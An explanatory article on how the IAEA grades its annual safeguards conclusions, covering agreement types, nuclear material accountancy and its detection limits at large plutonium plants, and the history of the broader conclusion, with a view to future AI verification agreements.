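# IAEA Safeguards Conclusions as Graded Statements of Compliance, and Whether AI Agreements Could Use Them

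## What the IAEA checks and what it reports each year

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body in Vienna that checks whether states keep their nuclear material out of weapons. It was founded in 1957 and is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system, according to *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. Its checks are called safeguards, and they combine bookkeeping, inspection and technical analysis. Nuclear material means uranium, plutonium and thorium in the forms that safeguards cover.

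Each year the IAEA reports what it can conclude about every state where it applies safeguards. Its strongest conclusion is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. A narrower conclusion covers only the material the state declared. For some states, and for some of the material in one state, the IAEA currently draws no conclusion. Inspectors under a future international agreement on AI would also have to state how much they had established. The IAEA has long done this, and its website lists annual safeguards conclusions back to 2003.

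### The treaty and the agreements under it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and keep their right to civil nuclear technology. In return, the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to bring into force an agreement that puts its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, so that its promise can be checked.

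That agreement is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the Agency applied safeguards under such agreements in 182 states in 2025. It gives the Agency both a right and an obligation to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The sole purpose is to verify that nobody diverts the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Because the agreement covers all such material, the Agency's authority extends beyond what the state declares. A declaration therefore has to be complete (it leaves nothing out) as well as correct (what it contains is true).

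A state first reports its stock of nuclear material, and inspectors verify the report. The state then reports any changes, which inspectors also verify. The full procedures start only when uranium or thorium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope most useful in reactors and bombs. For material at an earlier stage, the agreement requires only certain reports on exports and imports.

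Comprehensive agreements give the Agency the duty and authority to check that a state's declarations are complete, but its tools for doing so are limited, as the Secretariat (the staff under the Director General) acknowledged in the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The additional protocol, a further agreement created to remedy this, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the Agency's work, approved the model text in 1997. By the end of 2025, 138 states with comprehensive agreements also had a protocol in force. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) describes the two agreements together as the current verification standard under the treaty. This is a political position, and the protocol remains legally optional. In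 2019, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were among the states without one.

Other states have taken on fewer obligations. A small quantities protocol suspends many of the safeguards procedures for a state with little or no nuclear material. The original 1974 text suspends most of them. In 2005 the Board approved a revised text, which is not open to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility. A state with the revised text must also send the Agency a first report of its nuclear material, and inspectors may again make ad hoc and special inspections there. Each state with the original text must agree to the change, and twenty years later some had not.

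India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Their item-specific agreements apply safeguards only to the nuclear material, facilities and other items that each agreement lists. In 2019 Pakistan had ten such agreements in force, and India and Israel had one each. These agreements are stricter than a comprehensive agreement in one respect, since they rule out any military purpose and not only explosives. But a clean conclusion for a listed reactor does not rule out a weapons programme elsewhere in the country. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most outside experts believe that Israel has them.

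The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but they accept some by choice through voluntary offer agreements. Each state lists eligible facilities, and the IAEA selects from that list. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency counted only ten selected facilities across all five states for 2024 in *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, its Japanese summary of that year's results. The IAEA makes its selection partly to serve its own needs. It may choose a facility to gain experience with new methods or equipment, or because checking material in the exporting country costs less than checking it after it arrives in a state with a comprehensive agreement.

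Under these agreements a state may also withdraw material from safeguards. This is why the Secretariat concludes that, in nuclear-weapon states, material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities "or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements allow. For 2019 the Secretariat reported no withdrawals in France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, but did not list China.

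### Who declares, who concludes and who receives the report

Each state makes its declarations through a national or regional authority, which keeps the accounts of nuclear material, reports to the IAEA and arranges access for inspectors. The quality of this work varies a great deal. When the Secretariat reviewed 2019, some states had still not set up the accounting system that their agreements require, and it singled out 19 states that had yet to send either their first inventory report or their first declarations under an additional protocol.

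The IAEA Secretariat carries out verification and draws the conclusions. In 2024 it conducted more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and smaller sites, according to the IAEA's summary of that year's results. In 2019 nuclear verification cost €142.9 million from the regular budget plus €20.2 million from extrabudgetary contributions, a modest sum for a worldwide inspectorate.

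The Board receives the conclusions in the Safeguards Implementation Report, a restricted document that covers one calendar year. The report for 2019 is dated 29 April 2020, and the Board discussed the report for 2025 at its meeting of 8–12 June 2026, about half a year after the end of the year it covers. In 2020 the Director General invited the Board to "take note" of the report, which he does not ask it to approve, and separately to authorise the release of its opening parts. Those parts are the Safeguards Statement, which for 2019 filled little more than a page, and a longer background section that gives the reasoning and names the states under each conclusion. On 9 June 2026 Australia's representative also asked for the Statement for 2025 to be published (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

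The rest of the report is restricted, but a copy of the full 2019 edition appeared on the website Arms Control Law. Its table of contents lists material that outsiders normally don't see, including data on safeguards activities in each state, estimates of what safeguards cost in each state, and a chapter on difficulties with information, access and cooperation. The published part therefore gives readers the conclusion for each state and the general method, but little of the evidence in any particular case.

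The Board decides separately whether a state has breached its agreement, and may draw on the report in doing so. On 10 June 2026, the Board adopted a resolution on Iran, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. One of the resolution's grounds is that the Secretariat could not draw a conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had declared earlier, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

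### Findings and conclusions

Nearly every paragraph of the Statement gives a finding and then a conclusion. The Secretariat first reports that it "found no indication" that anyone had diverted declared material from peaceful activities. It then writes "On this basis" and states its conclusion, for instance that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The conclusion is a claim about what happened to the material, which the Secretariat infers from the results of its search.

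The inference needs support, because inspectors who never visited a plant would also find no indication of diversion there. The IAEA's web page *Drawing safeguards conclusions* lists the requirements. The Agency must have carried out enough safeguards activities in the state, evaluated all the relevant information it has from any source, dealt with the anomalies and inconsistencies it found, and judged whether anything that remains would amount to a safeguards concern. If this work is inadequate, finding "no indication" is weak evidence, and the Secretariat should withhold the conclusion.

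The findings have grown more specific. For states with comprehensive agreements, the website now includes a finding that the Statement for 2019 lacked: no indication of undeclared production or processing of nuclear material at declared sites. This would cover an operator putting unreported uranium into a declared reactor to make plutonium, even if all the declared material were still in place.

Both halves concern a past year. The Secretariat concludes that material "remained" in peaceful activities and does not predict what the state will do with it next. It also makes no finding on compliance, and the word does not appear in the Statement for 2019.

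The table lists the possible conclusions and the number of states under each. The 2025 figures come from *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a summary of the Statement by Japan's nuclear regulator. The 2024 figures come from the IAEA and JAEA.

| Agreement in force | Finding | Conclusion | States, 2025 | States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, all evaluations complete | No indication of diversion of declared material; no indication of undeclared material or activities | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the "broader conclusion") | 75 | 75 |
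| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | No indication of diversion of declared material; work on undeclared material continues | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 63 | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol | No indication of diversion of declared material | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 32 | 31 |
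| Comprehensive agreement, no additional protocol: Iran in 2025 | No indication of diversion at sites that the attacks of June 2025 did not affect; material at some attacked sites beyond verification | Declared material at the unaffected sites remained in peaceful activities; no conclusion for the material beyond verification | 1 | none |
| Comprehensive agreement with an original small quantities protocol | None that could support a conclusion | No conclusion | 11 | 15 |
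| Item-specific agreement (India, Israel, Pakistan) | No indication of diversion of safeguarded material or misuse of safeguarded items | The material, facilities and items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |
| Voluntary offer agreement and additional protocol (the five nuclear-weapon states) | No indication of diversion of safeguarded material | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows | 5 | 5 |
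| Party to the treaty, comprehensive agreement not yet in force | None | No conclusion | 3 | 3 |

The Agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025 and drew at least a partial conclusion for 179 of them. The three treaty parties in the last row are not among the 190. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, brought agreements into force in 2026. The count also excludes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Inspectors have carried out no verification there since April 2009, and the Secretariat draws no conclusion about it. The Agency applies safeguards in Taiwan and draws the broader conclusion for it, but leaves it out of the count because it does not list Taiwan as a state.

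Iran has its own row because the Secretariat drew a conclusion for only some of its nuclear material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Agency has been unable to verify the material at some of them since. The Secretariat drew the usual conclusion for declared material elsewhere in the country. The Japanese regulator's summary adds that the unverified material raises a proliferation concern. That distinguishes Iran from a small state with an outdated protocol, for which the Secretariat also withholds a conclusion.

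The row for original small quantities protocols first appeared in the Statement for 2024. A year earlier, according to JAEA, all 45 states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol had received the conclusion on declared material. For 2024, 14 of those 45 states received no conclusion, nor did one state with an additional protocol. Nobody had accused these states of anything. The Secretariat had decided that the original protocol text gave it too little basis for a credible conclusion, so a state could lose the conclusion on declared material without changing its conduct.

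The broader conclusion is in the top row, but a higher row might reflect stronger evidence about the same material, a wider search, or simply more signed agreements. A state that brings an additional protocol into force gives inspectors more information and access, but it receives the same sentence about its declared material as before until the evaluation is complete. Then one word changes, from "declared" to "all". The conclusion for a nuclear-weapon state covers only a few facilities, but nothing in its wording suggests that the Secretariat is less sure about them than about a power station in Japan.

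## The conclusion that declared material remained in peaceful use

For 2023, the Secretariat concluded for 107 states that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It had found no indication of diversion, or of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, in any of these states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". An unexplained removal therefore counts as diversion, even if inspectors cannot trace the material to a weapons program.

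The conclusion covers only declared material. In a state without an additional protocol, the Agency still looks for signs of undeclared material and would report any it found, but it cannot give credible assurance that there is none. Syria received the conclusion for 2023 although the Agency still thought it very likely that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour in 2007 had been a reactor that Syria should have declared. This suspicion did not contradict the conclusion, because Syria had never declared the building.

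The Secretariat can draw this conclusion even if inspectors did not verify every declared item that year. The European Union noted in June 2026 that conditions outside Ukraine's control have kept inspectors from some of the country's declared material. The Secretariat still drew a conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, though not the broader one. Some material also leaves safeguards lawfully. A comprehensive agreement prohibits only the use of material in nuclear explosives, so a state may withdraw uranium to fuel a submarine reactor once it has made an arrangement with the Agency. It may also ask the Agency to exempt small quantities.

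### Keeping the accounts

The conclusion rests on bookkeeping, which the IAEA calls nuclear material accountancy. It begins with the records that plant operators keep of their material.

A state's initial report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement enters into force. The Agency divides the state's facilities into material balance areas, which are zones where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside.

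The operator then logs every change to the nuclear material in each area, such as a delivery, a shipment, or plutonium produced or uranium used up in a reactor. The state reports these changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. The Agency matches shipments with receipts, including those between states, and lists any mismatch above a small cut-off, about 16 grams for plutonium.

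Periodically, and as standard practice once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating everything on hand. Within 30 days the state sends the Agency a material balance report and a list of every batch. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg, its books should show 450 kg. If the operator then measures 447 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

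How alarming a nonzero MUF is depends on the plant. Fuel assemblies at a power station are separate, numbered objects, so the MUF should be zero, and any other figure is grounds for an investigation. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, handles its material as liquid and powder. Every measurement has some error and material sticks to the equipment, so the IAEA expects a MUF other than zero. The MUF can also be negative, meaning that the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

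### Checking the accounts

An operator could hide a diversion by taking material out of a container and leaving the records unchanged. Inspectors can discover this only by measuring the container. Alternatively, the operator could adjust the records to match what remained and let the loss appear in the material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping that it would pass for measurement error. Inspectors then have to judge whether the MUF is too large to be measurement error. The IAEA also plans for dummy fuel assemblies and for plants that lend each other material during inspections. It can counter the lending by inspecting both plants at the same time.

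Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they take random samples. For a group of similar items the basic formula is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the group, β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items that someone would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern. Take a store of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and suppose that inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg. Somebody would have to empty at least four containers. To have a 90% chance of picking one of those four, inspectors must check 88 of the 200. A 50% chance takes 32 checks and a 20% chance takes 11. The IAEA commonly uses these three probabilities and calls them high, medium and low.

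The formula assumes that an inspector who checks an emptied container will notice. If the operator instead took 40 grams from each of the 200 containers, each would be short by only 2%, and a quick radiation reading could easily miss that. Inspectors therefore divide their sample among methods, using simple ones to catch mostly empty containers, more accurate ones to catch partial removals, and reserving the most precise measurements for small shortfalls.

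Between visits, the Agency relies on containment and surveillance, meaning seals, cameras and radiation monitors. These are meant to provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that the material inspectors last measured is still where they left it. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, but inspectors must also examine the sealing wire and the container itself, because someone could have cut through a wall and left the seal intact. Some seals contain a battery-powered circuit that logs each opening of a fibre-optic loop.

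Continuity of knowledge saves much remeasurement. Some power reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors cannot count the fuel while the core is closed. They rely on the seal from their last visit and check the fuel when the operator next opens the reactor. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities, while it collected 565 samples of nuclear material.

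When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the Agency verifies the material again, because the failure alone does not show that any is missing. The value of seals and cameras is therefore limited by how accurately the Agency can measure the material.

### The four parameters

Since no inspectorate can show that every gram of declared material is in place, the IAEA can instead assess how likely its checks were to detect the loss of a given amount within a given time, at a given false-alarm rate.

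The amount is the significant quantity, which the Glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). These figures allow for losses during processing and manufacture, so they are not critical masses (the least material that can sustain a chain reaction).

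Detection time is the time available for noticing a step towards a weapon, for instance the time between the diversion of material and its being ready for use. The Agency uses it to plan how often to check, starting from estimates of how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a bomb. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic and assume that the state has already built and tested its facilities and made all the non-nuclear parts. The table combines the Glossary's figures with the Agency's detection goals, as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, set them out in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

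| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Unirradiated highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
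| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA (2025) still applied the one-month goal to highly enriched uranium when it reported that its check of Iran's stock was overdue. A month is longer than the Agency estimates it would take to turn separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium into bomb parts. A state with everything else ready could therefore finish the parts between two on-time checks, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

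Detection probability is the chance that the checks would reveal a diversion if one had happened. It combines the chance of picking a tampered item with the chance of recognising it as one. False alarm probability is the chance that the statistics indicate missing material when nobody has taken any. The Agency generally sets this low, since each alarm means an investigation and an implied accusation, and the Glossary gives 1% as an example. According to Lyman, an advisory group to the Agency in the 1970s recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% with a false alarm probability of 5%. A more sensitive alarm raises both probabilities, because it catches smaller losses but also goes off more often when no material is missing.

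### A large plutonium plant

Measurement error limits what a material balance can reveal. Let σ be the standard deviation of the MUF, that is, the typical size of the gap that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, inspectors who want no more than 5% false alarms must ignore any shortfall below 1.645σ. For a real loss to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, it must be larger by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that they can detect this reliably is therefore

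1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, inspectors need a σ of about 2.4 kg.

A plant on the scale of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The Glossary gives 1% as the expected uncertainty of a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant, so σ is about 80 kg. The smallest reliably detectable loss is then about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg. With the stricter false alarm rate of 1% and a detection probability of 90%, the result for the 8,000 kg plant is 289 kg.

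A smaller loss could still set off the alarm. A loss of about 132 kg, the alarm threshold, would do so half the time. But a loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth of plutonium, would set it off in only about 6% of cases, compared with 5% when nothing was missing, so inspectors can learn almost nothing from the annual balance alone about whether that much is gone.

Most facilities are much easier to check. Inspectors count fuel assemblies at reactors, and the expected uncertainty is 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants and 0.3% for uranium fuel factories. It rises to 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste, so plutonium becomes much harder to account for once it ends up in a waste drum.

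### How far other measures close the gap

Operators can close the balance more often, so less material passes through between counts. If the same plant works 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week. With an error of 1%, a weekly balance has a σ of 1.6 kg and would reliably reveal a loss of about 5.3 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. A monthly balance would reliably reveal a loss of about 22 kg. Miller also found that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of 8 kg from a large plant.

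A full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because the operator has to shut the plant down, clean out the equipment, measure what comes out and resolve discrepancies. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by estimating how much material is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. Errors in those estimates add to the σ of each balance. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, fifty tests a year would produce two or three false alarms even if no material had been diverted.

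Slow diversion is harder to detect. Someone who took 160 grams a week would have 8 kg after 50 weeks, and no single weekly balance would show it. Inspectors can add the balances together. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel, so σ for the year is about 11 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 37 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every week, and repeating the measurement does not help. If all the error were of this kind, σ for the year would be back at 80 kg. A real plant lies between these extremes, and its operator gains more from better calibration than from repeating measurements.

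Cameras, seals and radiation monitors could reveal someone carrying a container of plutonium out through a door, even if the material balance is imprecise. They do not make the balance more precise, though, and they cannot fully replace it. When the camera record has a gap, the Agency falls back on verifying the material again. At a reactor this means counting assemblies, but at a plant like Rokkasho it can bring back the measurement uncertainty that the cameras were meant to compensate for. How much containment and surveillance compensate for that uncertainty depends on how well they cover every exit, including the pipes, and the 3.29σ formula cannot express that amount.

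Japan and the Agency have continued to build such systems. They jointly run a laboratory at the Rokkasho plant, and the J-MOX fuel factory is to have unattended instruments that send data off-site, according to *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement to the Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna.

### Objections to the quantities and the goals

Some critics think the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the significant quantity of 8 kg. In the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, argued that the figure should be nearer 1 kg because a skilled designer could make a weapon with much less than 8 kg. The IAEA's definition, however, allows for material lost in processing. A state that diverted 8 kg and lost a quarter of it would have 6 kg left for the bomb.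 This is a reasonable defence of the figure for a state making a simple first weapon, but a weaker one for a state that could recover its scrap or build a more efficient weapon.

A lower figure would have very different effects at different sites. In the store of 200 containers, inspectors looking for a loss of 1 kg would have to assume that somebody had tampered with only one container, and they would need 180 checks instead of 88 to have a 90% chance of picking it. The Agency could do that at some expense. At the reprocessing plant the change would hardly matter, since inspectors cannot reliably detect a loss of even 8 kg from the annual balance.

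Lyman, following Miller, objected that the Agency could not meet its detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk, and he listed cases in which operators for years could not explain gaps in their accounts. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokaimura, Japan, the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but its instruments for measuring such residue had an uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg, so the Agency could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The operator refused to cut open the equipment until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacement, and by November 1996 had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

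In January 2003 Japan disclosed a larger gap at the reprocessing plant in the same town. Since 1977 the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium than the calculated content of its spent fuel, a difference of nearly 3%. Months later Japan attributed 106 kg of this to liquid waste, 12 kg to fuel cladding and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could measure plutonium in waste and cladding well enough to give such exact figures.

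Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, provides evidence both for and against relying on material accountancy. In 2005 the operator, British Nuclear Fuels, found that a broken pipe had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months, although the company and the European safeguards inspectorate had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". Lyman concluded that the claim had been a bluff. But several of the safety instruments had failed, and the plant's safeguards staff were the first to notice a problem, when the accounts stopped matching. The accounts revealed a loss of more than 20 significant quantities, but far too late to meet a goal of detection within one month.

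No one showed that plutonium had been diverted in any of these cases, and British Nuclear Fuels likewise said that a MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield did not mean that material had left its plants. Lyman's argument, which does not depend on an actual diversion, is that for months or years nobody could have ruled one out, while the goals call for an answer within a month.

He also used weaker evidence, taking it as a sign of little progress that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing had stayed at 1% from 1990 to 2001. The figure is still 1% in the 2022 Glossary, but the IAEA explains there that it set its expected uncertainties in the 1970s from operating experience and regards them as achievable in normal operation. The unchanged figure therefore shows little about how well the best plants now measure. The IAEA regularly updates a separate set of target values for individual measurements.

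Lyman also suggested that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the public would accept more false alarms in exchange for better detection, as people do at airports. Accepting more false alarms could help at a plant whose σ is already close to 2.4 kg, but not where the annual balance has a σ of 80 kg. There, to detect a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time, inspectors would have to raise an alarm in about 94% of the years in which nothing was missing.

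The IAEA once set more modest goals for such plants by using the 3.29 formula to calculate what accounting could detect at each one. The term for these goals no longer appeared in the inspection criteria it issued in 1991. Some observers saw the change as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suspected that it hid how poor the results were. The Agency now presents its timeliness goals as performance targets for planning how much verification to do. In the Glossary, it accepts that "absolute assurance" is impossible and aims for credible assurance. It also counts on deterrence, since a state considering diversion cannot be sure of escaping detection. After removing plutonium, a state must still convert it to metal to make a bomb, perhaps at a secret site, and inspectors may detect that step instead.

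This is a reasonable defence of the system as a whole, but it gives less support to the conclusion about declared material, which is a claim about the plutonium in the plant. Where the material balance is too imprecise to detect a loss of 8 kg, the conclusion depends on cameras, seals, operating data and the operator's cooperation. A state intent on diversion would not offer the "open and full cooperation" that members of the Rokkasho safeguards design team called the most important factor in their success, as Lyman pointed out.

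The problem affects few places. In 2005 Rokkasho was the only large commercial reprocessing plant where the IAEA applied safeguards, and most states have no comparable plant. But Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to its Permanent Mission in Vienna. The broader conclusion therefore depends on the same accounts, with the same margin of error at a large plutonium plant.

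## The broader conclusion that all material remained in peaceful use

The broader conclusion is that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, including any the state may have hidden. It requires one more finding than the declared-material conclusion. The Secretariat must have found no indication of diversion or of undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and also no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

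In NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a collection of papers from a dialogue between Russian and US experts, Mark Hibbs, Vladimir Kuchinov, Laura Rockwood and Alexander Tuzov give an example that involves all three findings. Suppose a state has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. It could take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another secret site. Taking the uranium is diversion of declared material, and irradiating the targets is undeclared production at a declared site. Making the targets and extracting the plutonium are undeclared activities. A state with its own unreported uranium would not need to divert any from the plant, so its accounts would balance.

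The Secretariat explained in its report for 1999 that it must draw the conclusion about declared material before the broader one. Declared material is part of all material, so a state can have the narrower conclusion without the broader one, but not the reverse.

The conclusion also covers only territories where both the state's comprehensive agreement and its additional protocol apply. According to the IAEA, the conclusion for 2019 covered the Netherlands in Europe but not Aruba or Curaçao, and New Zealand but not the Cook Islands or Niue, because no additional protocol applied in the excluded territories.

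### Clean statements before 1991

For its first decades, the Secretariat drew a single conclusion for all safeguarded material, regardless of the state or type of agreement. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, by the safeguards specialists Bytchkov and Carlson, traces how the wording changed. In the first report, which covered 1976, the Secretariat concluded that none of the 41 states it had inspected had diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material. It added that it was "confident that in these States there was no diversion at all".

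The Secretariat had become more careful by its report for 1980. It had detected no anomaly that would indicate diversion or misuse, so it considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the material under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities "or was otherwise adequately accounted for". The last phrase allowed for material that reactors had consumed, that had decayed, or that the Agency had exempted.

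The report for 1990, dated 30 April 1991, contained much the same clean statement. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. They were working under a United Nations Security Council resolution, passed after the Gulf War, that obliged Iraq to reveal and give up its weapons programmes. To check whether Iraq had revealed everything, the Agency used sources that were new to it, including records of dual-use imports, intelligence from other governments, satellite images and environmental samples.

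The clean statements had covered only material under safeguards, so a state could develop a hidden programme alongside its declared one without contradicting them. Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 to 2013, writes in her 2014 article *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that inspectors at the time looked for unreported production at declared sites, particularly research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in a state.

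In its Statement for 1991, the Secretariat reported that Iraq had failed to declare certain nuclear activities and to place all its material under safeguards. It also admitted that, given its limited information and existing practices, "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection by the Agency", especially at undeclared sites. Readers could now see that earlier statements had covered only the declared part of each state's nuclear programme, and that the Agency had had little means of knowing how large the rest was.

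### Correctness and completeness

The Board had begun to respond before that Statement appeared. In September 1991 it asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of the inventory of South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1992, through a summary by its chairman, it affirmed the Agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities in a state with a comprehensive agreement was under safeguards. It also reiterated the Agency's right to special inspections, which can go beyond the places inspectors routinely visit.

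An early test came in North Korea, which made its first declaration of nuclear material in 1992. The Secretariat found an anomaly that raised doubts about whether the declaration was complete, and in February 1993 the Board decided that access to further information and places was "essential and urgent". The Secretariat wrote in its Statement for 1992 that it could not confirm that the declaration was correct and complete, and in the next Statement that it could not conclude that there had been no diversion. So the Agency could detect signs of undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement alone, but it did not get the access it needed to settle the question. Since 1994 inspectors have never been able to do all the work that North Korea's safeguards agreement provides for.

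At the end of 1993 the Secretariat started Programme 93+2, a review of how to strengthen safeguards. It sorted the possible measures into two groups, the first of which the Agency could adopt under existing agreements. The most important measure in this group was to evaluate everything known about a state together, instead of judging each plant separately as the Agency had done before. The group also included environmental sampling, satellite imagery and earlier notice of the design of new plants.

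The second group, which needed the consent of states, became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. Under a protocol, the state reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including factories that make parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them go beyond the agreed points in a declared plant to other buildings on the site and to related locations elsewhere. They may use it to check that a location has no undeclared material or activities, to resolve a question about the state's reports, or to confirm that a plant reported as closed has shut down.

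The report for 1999 contained the first results, a "further conclusion" about two states with protocols. The table shows how the wording changed from that report to the present form, as Bytchkov and Carlson quote it.

| Year covered | What the Secretariat concluded |
|---|---|
| 1976 | No diversion of a significant quantity of safeguarded material in 41 inspected states |
| 1980 and 1990 | Reasonable to conclude that material under safeguards remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise accounted for |
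| 1991 | A general conclusion about safeguarded material, plus separate findings on Iraq |
| 1999 | A general conclusion, plus one on the absence of undeclared material and activities in two states |
| 2000 | For 140 states, safeguarded material remained in peaceful activities or was otherwise accounted for; for seven of them, all material had been placed under safeguards and remained so |
| 2003 | Separate conclusions for each group of states, according to type of agreement and additional protocol |
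| 2005 | For states with the broader conclusion, all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |

The report for 2003 regrouped states, so one sentence no longer described very different degrees of access. This made it clear that the Secretariat was claiming less about a state without a protocol than about one whose evaluation was complete.

The change two years later was smaller, but it affects what would prove the conclusion wrong. Until then, the Secretariat concluded that all material in the state "had been placed under safeguards". A forgotten drum of uranium in a university store would have made that false. It would not falsify the present conclusion that all material remained in peaceful use, because the uranium was never used for anything else. The Secretariat now addresses undeclared material in its findings, where it reports only that it saw no indication of any. Bytchkov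 and Carlson consider that finding the only part the Agency can state with certainty.

### Whether the Agency may judge completeness without a protocol

In *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Law, law professor Daniel Joyner disputed the IAEA's view that a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone obliges it to verify that a state's declarations are complete. He argued that unless the state has also brought an additional protocol into force, the Agency may judge only whether declared material has stayed in peaceful use. Iran had signed a protocol but not ratified it, and the Director General kept reporting that he could not conclude that all of Iran's material was in peaceful activities. Joyner said the Agency could not lawfully apply that test to Iran, and that Iran fully complied under the lawful one.

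Both sides begin with paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which all comprehensive agreements are modelled. It extends the Agency's right and obligation to "all source or special fissionable material". Rockwood and Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, take those words at their plain meaning. Ford debated Joyner in a series of essays, *IAEA Legal Standards*, and headed one of his replies "'All' materials means all materials".

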